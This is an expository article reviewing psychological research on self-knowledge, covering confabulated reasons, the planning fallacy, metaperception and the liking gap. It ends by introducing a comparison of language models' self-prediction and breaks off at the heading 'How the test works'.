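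Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, write that the 1977 article was cited constantly but that no research program had continued its work. They used a method that avoids the problem of matching accounts. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Many didn't notice the switch and gave reasons anyway, and these reasons differed very little from the ones people gave for their real choices. Someone explaining a choice she never made can't be reporting her actual reasons for it. The result shows that a sincere and detailed explanation isn't good evidence that someone has access to her actual reasons, though it doesn't prove that people's explanations of their real choices are wrong.

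People may trust introspection even when it misleads them. Pronin and Kugler (2007) studied why people see bias in others more readily than in themselves. They found that people judge others' bias from behavior but judge their own by looking for biased thoughts. When they find none, they conclude that they were fair. Forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Someone predicting whether she will give blood might rely on her sincere intention to do so, without considering how often she has intended to before and not followed through.

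### Forecasting enjoyment from someone else's report

Many choices depend on how much a person expects to enjoy something, and another person's experience can be a better guide to that than her own imagination. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Students who knew only how much another student had enjoyed meeting the man made more accurate predictions than students who had information about him. The result was the same when students predicted how they would feel after a peer evaluated them. Yet people believed that information about the event would be more useful than a stranger's reaction to it.

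Part of the explanation may be *focalism*, which the psychologist Rimma Teper gives as a reason why people overestimate their future emotions. They concentrate on the event and forget everything else that will affect how they feel at the time. A student who has already been on the date reports how she felt with those other influences included, such as a headache or a pleasant conversation.

The speed-dating experiment had only 25 participants and the other had 88, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Relying on another person's report should also work less well when tastes differ, as when a vegetarian hears a friend praise a steakhouse. The student who supplied the report didn't know the forecaster better than the forecaster knew herself, and probably didn't know her at all. Her report was a base rate from a sample of one, but it was still more useful than imagining the date.

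### When self-forecasts are better

Self-forecasts should do best when the outcome depends on a fact the observer doesn't know. A man who has booked a flight for election day knows he won't be at his polling place, while a friend who knows only how much he cares about politics will expect him to vote. His advantage comes from a fact rather than a feeling, so telling the friend would remove most of it. A secret plan to leave a job or a partner gives a similar advantage, but other people may not learn of the plan until it is carried out.

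People give their intentions too much weight when predicting what they will do, but intentions are still informative. In both studies by Poon and colleagues, people's self-predictions helped distinguish those who would finish from those who wouldn't, even after accounting for the obstacles they expected. Shoppers who were 100 percent certain they would finish were overconfident, since only 85 percent did, but that was higher than the 75 percent rate among all shoppers.

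Stable habits make self-forecasting easier because a person can predict her behavior from what she has always done, without special insight. She has usually seen more of that record than anyone else, but an observer who knows it can use it too. *Predicting future blood donor returns* (2002) followed 630 donors and found that intentions predicted later donations among people who had given blood four times or fewer, while past behavior predicted them among regular donors. For a regular donor, the clinic's records may therefore be as useful as asking her.

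Shrauger and colleagues' study of everyday events seems to show a more general advantage for self-prediction, but its participants were also the ones who later reported what happened.

Dunning advises people to predict their own behavior by asking what others would do in the same situation, or to let someone who knows them a little predict it. This should remove much of the bias, but asking only about others ignores useful private information. A student predicting whether she will give blood could instead start from the 20 percent of students who donated in Koehler and Poon's study and adjust for what she knows about herself. A strong intention should raise her estimate, and a history of missed appointments should lower it. If she is taking a medicine that disqualifies her from donating, she can set her estimate at zero, while an observer who knows only how keen she is would set it too high.

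## Predicting when a task will be finished

Someone predicting when she will finish a task is also well advised to start from what usually happens and then adjust for what she knows about herself. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term *planning fallacy* for the belief that one's own project will go as planned, even though one knows that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) gives the example of academics who carry home a full briefcase on Friday, intending to do everything in it, although they have never got past the first job or two on any previous weekend. The fallacy therefore combines an optimistic forecast with a realistic view of the past, so someone who doesn't remember being late is optimistic but isn't committing the fallacy.

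Kahneman and Tversky explained the error by distinguishing two ways of making a forecast. Suppose Laura expects to finish a report by Thursday because she plans to collect the figures on Monday and write on Tuesday and Wednesday. She is taking the *inside view* by working out how this particular task will go. To take the *outside view*, she would look at how long similar tasks took. If her last five reports each took two weeks, she should expect this one to take about as long, even if she can't say what will delay it.

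Kahneman had trouble taking the outside view himself. In a conversation excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), he recalls working on a new curriculum with a friend, an expert on such projects. The record of similar projects implied a 40 percent chance of failure, and the friend rated their group as slightly below average. Kahneman says the right answer was evident at the time, but he "idiotically" didn't act on it.

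Observers seem to take the outside view of other people's tasks more readily, but there is little evidence that they predict finishing times more accurately.

### How late people finish

Buehler and colleagues telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honors thesis and asked when they would submit it. On average the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5. These averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true average delay was longer. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished even by that date.

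Despite this bias, the students' best guesses correlated .77 with the actual times, so a course coordinator could have made good use of them by adding three weeks to each. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Buehler notes that conscientious people finish well before procrastinators, but both groups typically underestimate how long they will take.

Another 104 students predicted when they would finish two tasks that they intended to complete within a week. They expected schoolwork to take 5.8 days and said later that it had taken 10.7. They expected jobs such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment to take 5.0 days and said later that they had taken 9.2. Most of the schoolwork had a deadline, on average 12.9 days away. Students with deadlines expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Their deadlines correlated much more strongly with when they finished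 (r = .82) than with when they had predicted they would finish (r = .23).

People may be fairly good at judging how much work a task involves and still misjudge when they will finish it. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, followed 125 people who completed a project such as renovating a bathroom or writing an essay. They expected to spend 17.4 hours on the work and reported spending 17.3. But they expected to finish 3.3 days before the deadline and finished 2.2 days before it. They started 0.7 days later than planned, so about two thirds of the delay occurred before they began work.

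### Whether outsiders predict better

To compare people's predictions about themselves with observers' predictions, Buehler and colleagues used a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Students had one or two weeks to complete it, and the computer recorded when they did. Forty-one of these students predicted their finishing times without special instructions. The researchers then recruited 123 observers, three for each student, who read about the student and made their own predictions.

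Each of the three observers learned the student's age, sex, major and deadline, and when the student expected to finish. One also read the thoughts the student had written down while predicting, which were mostly plans. Another read how close to the deadline the student usually finished assignments, and the third read both. The students took 6.8 days on average to finish.

| | Student | Observer given plans | Observer given past record | Observer given both |
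|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction (days) | 5.5 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Average bias (days) | −1.3 | +1.2 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Average size of the miss (days) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Student finished by the predicted time | 29% | 66% | 68% | 71% |
| Correlation with actual time | .60 | .51 | .64 | .59 |

Observers avoided the students' optimism but were too pessimistic, predicting 8.5 days on average. Their errors were larger than the students' own, although the difference wasn't statistically significant, and with only 41 students the study could easily have missed a real one. Students finished by the observers' predicted times much more often than by their own, but this doesn't show that outsiders forecast better. A forecaster can always improve that score by naming a later date, and would reach 100 percent by predicting that everyone would take a year.

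The correlations are also weaker evidence of insight than they appear, for both students and observers. Across the whole tutorial experiment, students with a two-week deadline finished much later than those with a one-week deadline (9.1 days against 4.3). The reported statistics imply that the deadline alone correlated about .60 with finishing time. If the correlations in the table pool the two deadlines, as they seem to, someone who knew only the deadline could have made predictions that correlated with finishing time about as well as anyone's.

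Observers relied heavily on the deadline, predicting that students would take 5.1 days when given one week and 11.7 days when given two. The three observers of the same student agreed with one another no better than chance (−.05), but this figure must exclude the effect of the deadline, which would have made their predictions more alike. Apart from the deadline, they seem to have had no shared idea of who would finish quickly, even though all three had seen the student's own prediction.

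Roy, Christenfeld and Jones (2012), in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration*, avoided this problem by using tasks with no deadline and putting the observer in the same room. They tossed a coin to decide which of two students would do a task while the other watched. The task was either counting 250 sheets of paper into stacks of ten or finding the spelling errors in a one-page story. Both students estimated the task's duration, before it began in some of the 106 pairs and after it ended in the others.

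The students doing the task were no more biased than those watching, and their average errors were similar (2.7 and 3.0 minutes, respectively). But when they predicted beforehand, the students doing the task had some idea whether they would be faster or slower than other people (r = .38), while the observers could not tell (r = −.06). The two sets of predictions correlated at .36, so both students were probably responding to the same visible cues, which were unrelated to speed.

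After the task, students and observers were equally accurate about how long it had taken (.54 and .55). The students' advantage in predicting the time therefore probably came from knowing how they usually work, which an observer can't learn in a few minutes. A friend who had often worked alongside them might have predicted it better than the observers did.

Earlier research that Roy and colleagues review supports the same conclusion. Of five studies that compared the two viewpoints at least indirectly, two found observers less optimistic and three found no difference in bias. In one of those three, Jørgensen's 2004 study of a software project, people who were going to work on the project predicted its completion more accurately than people who weren't involved.

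### Why people expect to finish early

Buehler and colleagues' main explanation is that people base their predictions on a plan. They asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 71 percent of a student's thoughts were about how the work would proceed, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing on Wednesday. Only 3 percent were about possible problems, and 7 percent were about past projects.

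In the tutorial study, students and observers wrote down different thoughts about the same forecast. Among the students, 93 percent wrote about their plans, 10 percent mentioned something that might go wrong, and 2 percent mentioned their past record. Among the observers, 43 percent mentioned possible problems and 48 percent the student's past. About a quarter of the observers mentioned the student's character, for example as a procrastinator, which none of the students did.

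Observers may have written more about the past because two thirds of them had just read about it, whereas the 41 students reported their own record only after making their predictions. However, other students in the same experiment reported their record first, and only about 12 percent of them mentioned it.

Knowing the student's record can't be the main reason for the observers' pessimism, since those who saw only the student's plans still predicted 8.0 days. This group also wrote about possible problems more than any other (59 percent). Buehler and colleagues suggest that students were busy planning how to do the task, whereas observers were judging whether the student's prediction was credible. This is plausible, because anyone asked to check a forecast will look for reasons to doubt it.

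There are two reasons to be cautious about this evidence. First, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, people don't report everything that influences them. Only 4 percent of students in the tutorial experiment mentioned the deadline, although it had a large effect on their predictions. They may have thought it too obvious to write down. Second, students who thought about the past were no less biased than those who didn't. Too few students thought about the past to test the idea properly, but if ignoring the past causes optimism, one would expect some difference.

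When people do remember being late, they may explain it away. An academic who got nothing done last weekend because her in-laws were visiting may expect to get everything done this weekend because they aren't coming. In the think-aloud study, students explained why they had once finished a project late and why a friend had done so. Independent raters judged the causes students gave for their own lateness to be more temporary and more specific to that project than the causes they gave for their friend's. But the students chose which occasions to describe, and they may have picked ones that really were unusual.

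People may also be optimistic because they want to finish soon. Roy and colleagues describe research in which people expecting a tax refund gave earlier predictions than other people for when they would complete their tax forms, but didn't submit them any earlier. Wanting to look efficient is a less likely explanation. Buehler and colleagues told some students that the researchers would check their predictions, and those students were just as optimistic as the rest. The paper-counting study suggests that bias can arise without any personal stake, since observers had the same bias as the students doing the work. But the students had little stake in it either, and might have been more biased about a task that mattered to them.

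In 2005, Roy, Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie argued instead that people do use the past when predicting how long a task will take, but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) supported this by finding similar errors in people's estimates of past and future durations. Underestimation also disappeared when the task was new to people, as expected if it comes from faulty memories of doing the task before.

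The memory explanation also helps account for cases in which people overestimate. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) studied tasks lasting 1 to 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks shorter than two minutes and underestimate that of longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. Exact length can't be the only factor, because students in the 2012 study also overestimated the spelling task, which took about four minutes. Their median prediction was 5.5 minutes, and their observers' was 6.0. For counting paper, which took about seven minutes, students predicted 5.0 and observers 4.0.

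Faulty memory explains errors about minutes of work better than it explains missed finishing dates. The students in the tutorial experiment remembered usually finishing assignments about one day before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial nearly four days before its deadline. Predictions based on their memories would have been too pessimistic. The tutorial may have been easier than the assignments they remembered, which shows how hard it can be to choose the right past tasks for an outside view.

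### Reducing bias and reducing error

Buehler and colleagues also used the tutorial to test whether people predict better when they consider their past. One group of students described how close to deadlines they usually finished, then predicted when they would finish the tutorial. A second group also described their usual pattern, but before predicting, they worked out when they would finish if they kept to it and described how that might happen. A control group made predictions without any reminder of their past.

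| | No reminder | Recalled the past | Applied the past to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average size of the miss (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Recalling the past made no difference by itself. Applying it to the tutorial removed the bias, but the predictions missed by as much as before. Some students were now too pessimistic, and their errors canceled out those of the students who were still too optimistic. The thesis predictions show how this works. Let L be the average number of days by which students finished after the predicted date, counting those who weren't late as zero, and let E be the average number of days by which they finished before it, counted in the same way. Then:

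average bias toward optimism = L − E

average size of the miss = L + E

For the students' best guesses, the bias was 21.6 days and the average miss was 22.6, so lateness (L) contributed about 22 days to the average miss and earliness (E) only 0.5. For the dates that assumed the worst, the bias fell to 6.9 days but the average miss was 23.2, so L was about 15 days and E about 8. Assuming the worst reduced L by about a week but raised E by about as much, so the average miss barely changed.

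Whether this is an improvement depends on the consequences of predicting too early or too late a date. A student who will lose a job offer if her thesis is late should prefer the pessimistic date, but that date would be no better for someone booking a typist for the day she finishes.

Other remedies have different effects on bias and error, and researchers have measured bias more often.

| Remedy | Optimistic bias | Size or pattern of errors |
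|---|---|---|
| Picturing the task as an outside observer would | Probably lower | Unclear |
| Breaking the task into parts | Lower in some studies | Unclear |
| Planning backward from the deadline | Close to zero | Possibly smaller errors |
| Reference-class forecasting for personal projects | Lower in three of four studies | Predictions sorted people no better in the one study described below |
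| Feedback on how long tasks really took | Probably lower | More accurate predictions |

*Third-person imagery* means picturing a task from an observer's viewpoint, with the aim of gaining some of an outsider's detachment. According to Wiese and colleagues, it may make people more willing to consider obstacles they would otherwise dismiss because they want to finish soon. But if it works by making people think like observers, it could also make them as pessimistic as the observers in the tutorial study.

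Breaking a task into parts, which psychologists call *unpacking*, should remind people of steps they would otherwise forget. Wiese and colleagues report that Kruger and Evans found less bias with this method in 2004, but that similar methods failed in other studies. Unpacking seems to help less when the task has few parts, the parts are easy or the task is far in the future. Asking for a detailed plan can even increase optimism, presumably because the plan makes success easier to imagine.

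Wiese and colleagues tested *backward planning*, in which people start with the last step before the deadline and work back to the present. Backward planners expected to finish their projects 2.8 days early and finished 2.6 days early. Forward planners expected to finish 3.9 days early but finished 2.0 days early. People who could plan in any order expected to finish 3.0 days early but finished 1.8 days early.

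Backward planning led to later predictions in all four of Wiese and colleagues' experiments, but it's less clear that the later predictions are why the bias disappeared. Among people who finished, backward planners' predictions were only 0.2 days later than those of people who planned in any order. Most of the difference in bias between these two groups arose because backward planners finished about 0.9 days earlier. In this smaller sample, the differences in predictions and finishing times could both be due to chance.

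Backward planning may have reduced error as well as bias. Combining each group's average bias with the spread of its errors gives a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 2.6 days for people who planned backward, 2.9 for those who planned in any order and 3.8 for those who planned forward. The advantage over people's ordinary way of planning is therefore small, at about 0.3 days.

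*Reference-class forecasting* turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster lists similar past projects, records how each one turned out and uses the whole set to estimate the most likely result this time. Wiese and colleagues cite evidence that the method has reduced delays and cost overruns in large construction projects, but in a critical review, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) say that questions remain about its validity and where it applies.

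Personal projects are harder to predict because people usually have only their memories to work from. *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future* (Friesdorf, 2020) tested the method on these projects in four studies with 1,425 participants. Friesdorf asked people how much earlier or later than expected they had finished similar projects, instead of how close to the deadline. Three of the four studies gave some evidence of less optimistic predictions.

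One of these studies, with university students, suggests why the method doesn't help more. Students who made ordinary predictions finished 0.7 days late on average, yet students in the study remembered finishing past projects slightly earlier than they had expected. People who remember this have no reason to predict a later finish. Strictly speaking, these students weren't committing the planning fallacy, because they didn't know they tended to be late. By contrast, students in a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues said they had finished about two thirds of their projects later than expected.

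In Friesdorf's study, reference-class forecasting also didn't make students' predictions correlate more strongly with their past records or their actual finishing times. She suggests that when the method reduces bias, it may do so by prompting people to make a crude adjustment that ignores how late they have each been in the past. A programming error lost the predictions of two of the six groups, including the group that used the full procedure, so the results are a weak test of that procedure.

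Measured durations may be more useful than remembered ones. *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008) reports three experiments in which people learned how long a task had taken before predicting how long it would take. College students learned how long they had taken on a similar paper-counting or essay-writing task. People recruited in places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades learned how long others had taken on average. Predictions became more accurate in all three experiments. These were predictions of working time, however, and Laura wouldn't learn from a record of hours worked that she tends to start late.

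Few of these remedies have had much independent testing, and no new replications of the 1994 experiments seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In a related 2004 study, Sanna and Schwarz reported that students avoided the planning fallacy by listing reasons they might do badly in an exam. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues tried to repeat this result but found no such benefit (*Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, conference poster, 2018).

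People can also make their predictions more accurate by changing what they do. Buehler recommends committing to do particular parts of a task at particular times, which makes people more likely to do them. An observer can't use this method because only the person doing the task can make and keep those commitments.

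## Knowing how one is seen by others

People also guess what others think of them. A man deciding whether to ask for a promotion, for example, needs some idea of how reliable his supervisor thinks he is. Researchers can check his guess by asking her, because she knows her own opinion even if she is wrong about him. This makes it much easier to find a criterion for accuracy, although she may be too polite to answer honestly.

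### Three ratings of one trait

A *metaperception* is a person's belief about how someone else sees him or her. *Meta-accuracy* is how closely such beliefs match what others actually think. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate how organized Ana is, from 1 to 7, and Ana also guesses Ben's rating:

- Ana rates herself 6.
- Ana thinks Ben rates her 5.
- Ben rates her 3.

Ana and Ben disagree by three points about how organized she is, and her metaperception (her estimate of Ben's rating) is two points too high. She realizes that Ben finds her less organized than she finds herself, but she underestimates the difference. We can't tell from these numbers whether Ana or Ben is right.

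Now suppose that Chloe rates Ana 5 and Dev rates her 7, and that Ana expects a 5 from all three. Her guess matches the average of their ratings, but she doesn't know that Dev thinks much more highly of her than Ben does. *Generalized meta-accuracy* is knowing how others see one on the whole, and *dyadic meta-accuracy* is knowing how their views differ from person to person.

Ben's 3 may have little to do with Ana, because he may give everybody about a 3. To find out, researchers need his ratings of other people and other people's ratings of Ana. In a *round-robin design*, everyone in a group rates everyone else and guesses how each of the others rated him or her. Kenny's *social relations model* then divides each rating and each guess into parts:

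Ben's rating of Ana = average rating + Ben's leniency + Ana's reputation + Ben's particular view of Ana

Ana's guess = average guess + how Ana thinks people see her + how lenient people think Ben is + how Ana thinks Ben's view of her is special

Generalized meta-accuracy is the correlation, across people, between how others generally see them and how they think others generally see them. Dyadic meta-accuracy is the correlation, across pairs, between what is unique to one person's view of the other and what the other thinks is unique to that view.

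### Reputation and particular opinions

David Kenny and Bella DePaulo applied the model to eight studies with 569 participants in all. Kenny and DePaulo (1993), in *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, include students who shared fraternities or dormitories and strangers who had just met, some of them on mock dates in an imaginary restaurant. Not every study was a full round robin, but in each one people judged several partners and several partners judged them. The average correlations were:

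| | Generalized meta-accuracy | Dyadic meta-accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | .51 | .13 |
| Liking | .47 | .18 |

People knew their general reputations fairly well but had little idea how particular people's views of them differed. The generalized figures are rough. Those for traits ranged from .22 to .73, and the average for liking would fall to .34 without an estimate of 1.00 from the mock dates, which involved only 56 people.

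The dyadic figures are low partly because people thought they made much the same impression on everyone. On average, 55 percent of the variation in their guesses reflected general beliefs about how they come across. But partners often disagreed with one another about the same person, especially about how much they liked that person.

People also made almost no allowance for how harsh or lenient a judge was. Kenny and DePaulo suspect that a man may know that a woman judges others harshly but believe that she is fond of him. Judges have some idea of how harsh they are. Pringle, Carlson and Rau (2023), in *Self-knowledge of perceiver effects*, asked people how positively they see others compared with most people, and their answers correlated .56 with how positively they rated photographs of strangers. The correlation was .40 for ratings of people they had just spent time with in a group.

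People may be better at knowing how different observers see them (dyadic accuracy) when the observers come from different parts of their lives. Researchers who compared parents, hometown friends and college friends found that people could detect the different impressions they made on each group. This is easier than telling apart the impressions of three strangers, because people often behave differently with their parents than with their friends and know that they do.

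### Being right without reading anyone

Someone can know her reputation without noticing how anyone reacts to her. If Ana assumes that everyone sees her as she sees herself, and they do, her beliefs about how they see her (her *metaperceptions*) will be accurate. Psychologists call this assumption *projection*.

Kenny and DePaulo think that people mostly infer how others see them from how they see themselves. In the studies they reviewed, self-ratings correlated .87 on average with people's beliefs about how others generally see them, after correction for measurement error. If people relied only on their self-views, the accuracy of these beliefs (generalized meta-accuracy) would equal .87 times the correlation between self-views and reputations. That correlation would need to be about .59 to produce the meta-accuracy of .51 for traits. Connelly and Ones's estimates of agreement between the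 self and all possible observers are higher than .59 for every Big Five trait, so projection of self-views could account for all of the accuracy. However, their estimates come largely from people who knew the target, and many of Kenny and DePaulo's participants were strangers.

People may also bring others around to their own view of themselves. Kenny and DePaulo describe an experiment by Swann and Ely (1984) in which participants met partners who had a different view of them. Over several interactions, the partners usually came to see participants as the participants saw themselves, except when the partner was confident and the participant wasn't.

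People can also guess who likes them by assuming that those they like will like them back. One of the reviewed studies followed college students who had just begun living in groups of eight. After a week, how much one student liked another correlated .40 with how much the other liked him, and .61 with how much he *thought* the other liked him. If his own liking had been the only source of his accuracy, his guesses would have correlated .40 × .61, or .24, with how much the other liked him. The actual dyadic accuracy was .35. By the eighth week, the same calculation gives .39, and the actual accuracy was .43. Assuming that liking is mutual could therefore explain most of what these students knew about who liked them.

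There is also evidence that people predict how others see them by considering how they have just behaved, not only what they think they are like. *ARRMA*, a paper on how pairs of people judge each other, describes an experiment in which students followed a script when dealing with others. The script had nothing to do with their usual character, but they still accurately predicted how others judged them. They may have done this by imagining how their scripted behavior looked, without reading anyone's reaction.

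### Holding the self-view constant

Carlson, Vazire and Furr (2011) tested whether people have *meta-insight*, which is knowing how others see one differently from how one sees oneself. According to the psychologist Peter Borkenau, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers controlled statistically for self-perception. If Ana expects Ben to rate her lower than she rates herself, and he does, projection can't explain why she was right. Carlson and colleagues found some meta-insight both with new acquaintances and with people who knew the target well.

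Let m be a person's metaperceptions, s her self-ratings and o an observer's ratings of her. Then:

meta-insight = (r_mo − r_ms × r_so) / √(1 − r_ms²)

The numerator is meta-accuracy minus the part projection would produce. *I still cannot see it* (Gallrein, Weßels and colleagues, 2016) reports all the necessary figures for three samples. Its correlations are across questionnaire items instead of across people, so they measure whether two descriptions of the same person rate the same items high and low.

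| | Germany, 2013 | Germany, 2016 | United States, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings and metaperceptions | .71 | .76 | .82 |
| Self-ratings and informants' ratings | .59 | .51 | .58 |
| Metaperceptions and informants' ratings | .55 | .56 | .61 |
| Meta-insight | .18 | .25 | .23 |

For the second German sample, the formula gives (.56 − .76 × .51) / √(1 − .76²), or about .27. Gallrein and colleagues got .25 because they calculated the value separately for each target and informant before averaging. People know something about how others see them differently from how they see themselves, but most of their meta-accuracy comes from views they share with those others.

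Some of this insight may be general knowledge about people. If Ana knows that friends usually rate each other kindly, she can expect her friends to rate her better than she rates herself on unflattering items, even if she knows nothing specific about them. Other researchers studied 52 groups of four acquainted students and found that general knowledge and insight into one's own case each contributed to metaperceptions, or beliefs about how others see one. Well-adjusted students projected their self-views onto acquaintances more than other students did, and were less aware of where those acquaintances saw them differently from how they saw themselves.

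According to *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, insight also tends to be stronger for observable traits such as extraversion than for less observable ones such as neuroticism. Laura can remember how much she talked at dinner and work out roughly how that looked, but she may not know whether anyone noticed that she was nervous.

### What others see and the person doesn't suspect

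Gallrein and colleagues define a blind spot more strictly than the Johari window does. Under their definition, a man's arrogance is a blind spot only if his friends find him arrogant and he neither considers himself arrogant nor suspects that they do. If he thinks he is modest but knows that his friends find him arrogant, his arrogance isn't a blind spot.

They measured blind spots in four steps:

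1. The target rated herself on a list of characteristics and rated how others see her on the same list. At least two informants, and usually more, also rated her.
2. For each informant, the researchers used the target's two sets of ratings to predict the informant's ratings as well as possible. They kept the *residuals*, which are the differences between the predicted and actual ratings.
3. They removed whatever informants typically see in targets in general that the targets miss.
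4. They correlated the remaining residuals of different informants who had rated the same target.

This correlation was .26 in the original 2013 study, which had 65 German targets and used 37 items. It would be about zero if the informants' remaining views were just private opinions or random error.

The 2016 paper reports two replications. In the German one, 73 students and their informants used 107 items covering the Big Five, self-esteem, personality problems and other characteristics. Friends chosen by the target might share a flattering view of her, so the researchers mostly recruited informants from her university class and included some who said they didn't much like her. The correlation was .23. Informants who disliked the target agreed at .16 with the friends and relatives she had nominated, so the shared views can't all come from affection or from gossip within one circle.

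The American replication used 29 items and 129 students, who nominated friends, siblings, roommates and former partners. The correlation was .29. Across all three samples it was .26, with a 95 percent interval from .25 to .28.

Imprecise ratings may account for part of this. Step 2 removes a target's knowledge only as far as her ratings capture it. Suppose a German target in the replication knew everything her informants agreed on, and her two sets of ratings correlated .76 instead of 1 only because of random error. Because informants agreed with one another at .55, their residuals would still correlate about .14. The actual correlation after step 2 was .32, so this kind of error probably explains less than half of it. It could explain more if the target made the same mistakes in both sets of ratings.

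A blind spot in this sense is measured against the informants' shared opinion, which may be wrong. If it is, the target is missing something about her reputation, but not about herself.

Blind spots varied greatly in size. Among American targets, informants' agreement about what the target had missed ranged from almost none to a correlation of .73. The views specific to one target were no more flattering than unflattering on average, so a person's blind spot may include strengths as well as faults.

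### Underestimating how much others like us

The views removed in step 3 were much more flattering. In the German replication, the more desirable a characteristic was, the more informants in general saw it in targets who didn't expect them to (r = .88 across items). So people typically don't realize how well others think of them.

Elsaadawy and Carlson found the same kind of error when they compared people's metaperceptions with others' ratings. They write in another SPSP article that people underestimate how positively both new acquaintances and people who know them well see most of their traits. They attribute this to projection, since people tend to see themselves less favorably than others do and assume that others share this view.

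That fits Körner and Schütz's finding that friends rated people more favorably than people rated themselves. It fits less well with Kim and colleagues' finding that strangers rated people lower than they rated themselves. If people assumed that such strangers saw them as they saw themselves, they would overestimate the strangers' opinions of them. Perhaps people who have just had a friendly conversation judge each other more kindly than strangers usually do.

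The best-known error of this kind is the *liking gap*. In *The Liking Gap in Conversations* (2018), Erica Boothby and her coauthors recruited 36 people around Yale University and had each talk for five minutes with a stranger of the same sex. Afterward, participants rated how much they liked the other person at 5.82 out of 7 on average, but estimated how much the other person liked them at only 5.17.

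These averages are enough to show an error because everyone in the study was also someone's partner, so the average liking received must equal the average liking given. People might have underestimated how much they were liked, or they might have been modest in what they reported. Boothby and colleagues think modesty is unlikely because the gap depended on shyness. It was 1.14 points among the shyest third and only 0.25 among the least shy, which wasn't statistically significant. But this argument isn't very strong, because shy people may also be more reluctant to report that somebody liked them.

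To learn why people make this mistake, Boothby and colleagues also had two assistants watch videos of the conversations and rate how much each person liked the other. These ratings predicted how much participants said they liked their partners, but didn't significantly predict how much the partners felt liked. The researchers conclude that people show that they like their partners, but the partners miss the signs because they are busy criticizing their own performance.

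That may be right, but the evidence from the videos is weak. Each additional point in the assistants' ratings went with 0.71 points more actual liking and 0.38 points more perceived liking. With only 15 conversations, each figure has a margin of error of about half a point, so the two may not really differ. The assistants could also watch each video twice without having to think of anything to say.

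The gap has appeared in other settings. The Psychologist describes a study in which strangers talked for as long as they liked, up to 45 minutes. However long they talked, people underestimated how much their partners enjoyed the conversation and liked them. Boothby and colleagues also found the gap in workshops for the public and among Yale students who shared dormitory suites, where it lasted several months.

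meinnaturwissenschaftsblog's *First Interactions* (2025) summarizes a later replication of the liking gap in a much larger sample, with more than 1,800 young adults in several kinds of getting-acquainted study. The researchers distinguished a *perceived* liking gap, between how much someone likes a partner and how much he thinks the partner likes him, from an *actual* gap, between how much he thinks the partner likes him and how much the partner reports liking him. The two can differ for any one person. If Ben likes Ana at 6, thinks she likes him at 5 and she actually likes him at 4, he has a perceived gap but overestimates how much she likes him.

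People underestimate, on average, how much others like them, but this doesn't mean that everyone does. Young (2025), in *Insecurity leads us to underestimate how much others like us*, reports that the gap between perceived and actual liking varies widely in size between people, although researchers have found it in children as young as five. She describes work by Hasagani Tissera and colleagues that links a larger gap to insecurity. Even when the average gap is large, people can still know who likes them most.

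People may instead overestimate the impression they make when they choose what others see. *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?* cites research in which Facebook users thought their posts made a better impression than they actually did. One possible reason is that readers who are unimpressed by a post usually just scroll past it.

### Knowing a reputation and rejecting it

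If people know things about their reputations that they leave out of their self-ratings, researchers might get better ratings by asking for their metaperceptions, or how they think others see them. Carlson tested this in her dissertation, *The Validity of Meta-Perceptions as a Measure of Personality*. For most traits and criteria, metaperceptions and self-ratings did equally well. Metaperceptions showed the clearest signs of an advantage in predicting everyday behavior and a person's reputation for it, and the evidence was strongest for extraversion, attractiveness and, to some extent, intelligence.

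Vazire found that friends judge some traits, including attractiveness and intelligence, better than people judge them in themselves. People may therefore be aware of some of what their friends know about them but not believe it. For example, a man might think he is brilliant, realize that his friends don't, and still rate himself as brilliant when a psychologist asks.

Kenny and DePaulo describe two experiments in which people kept their self-views even when they thought others saw them differently. In a 1975 study by Wyer and colleagues, women received feedback on their performance in front of an observer. They expected the feedback to change the observer's opinion of them, but it didn't change their opinion of themselves. Swann and Hill (1982) challenged people's self-views and then gave them a chance to act in ways that supported those views. People who did so kept their self-views even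 when they believed their partner remained unconvinced.

A person can know how others see them and reasonably disagree. Laura may know that her colleagues think she is calm and still be right that she is anxious. A man whose colleagues think he is careless has less reason to dismiss their opinion if they have seen him miss deadlines. He can find out whether they are right by looking up when he finished his last ten jobs, but only if he takes their opinion seriously enough to check.

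Kenny and DePaulo don't think people can ignore others' views forever. Someone whom team captains always pick last will probably conclude that they consider her a poor player, and may eventually agree with them. She will find it harder to keep her own view if those closest to her reject it too.

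## Whether language models predict their own behavior better than other models do

When someone judges herself more accurately than observers do, researchers can rarely tell whether she has privileged access or has just seen more of her own life, because observers seldom have the same evidence. Even the observers who read students' notes in Buehler and colleagues' tutorial experiment didn't have the students' memories. Researchers can make the evidence more equal with *language models*, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by training two models on the same records and comparing their predictions.

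### How the test works

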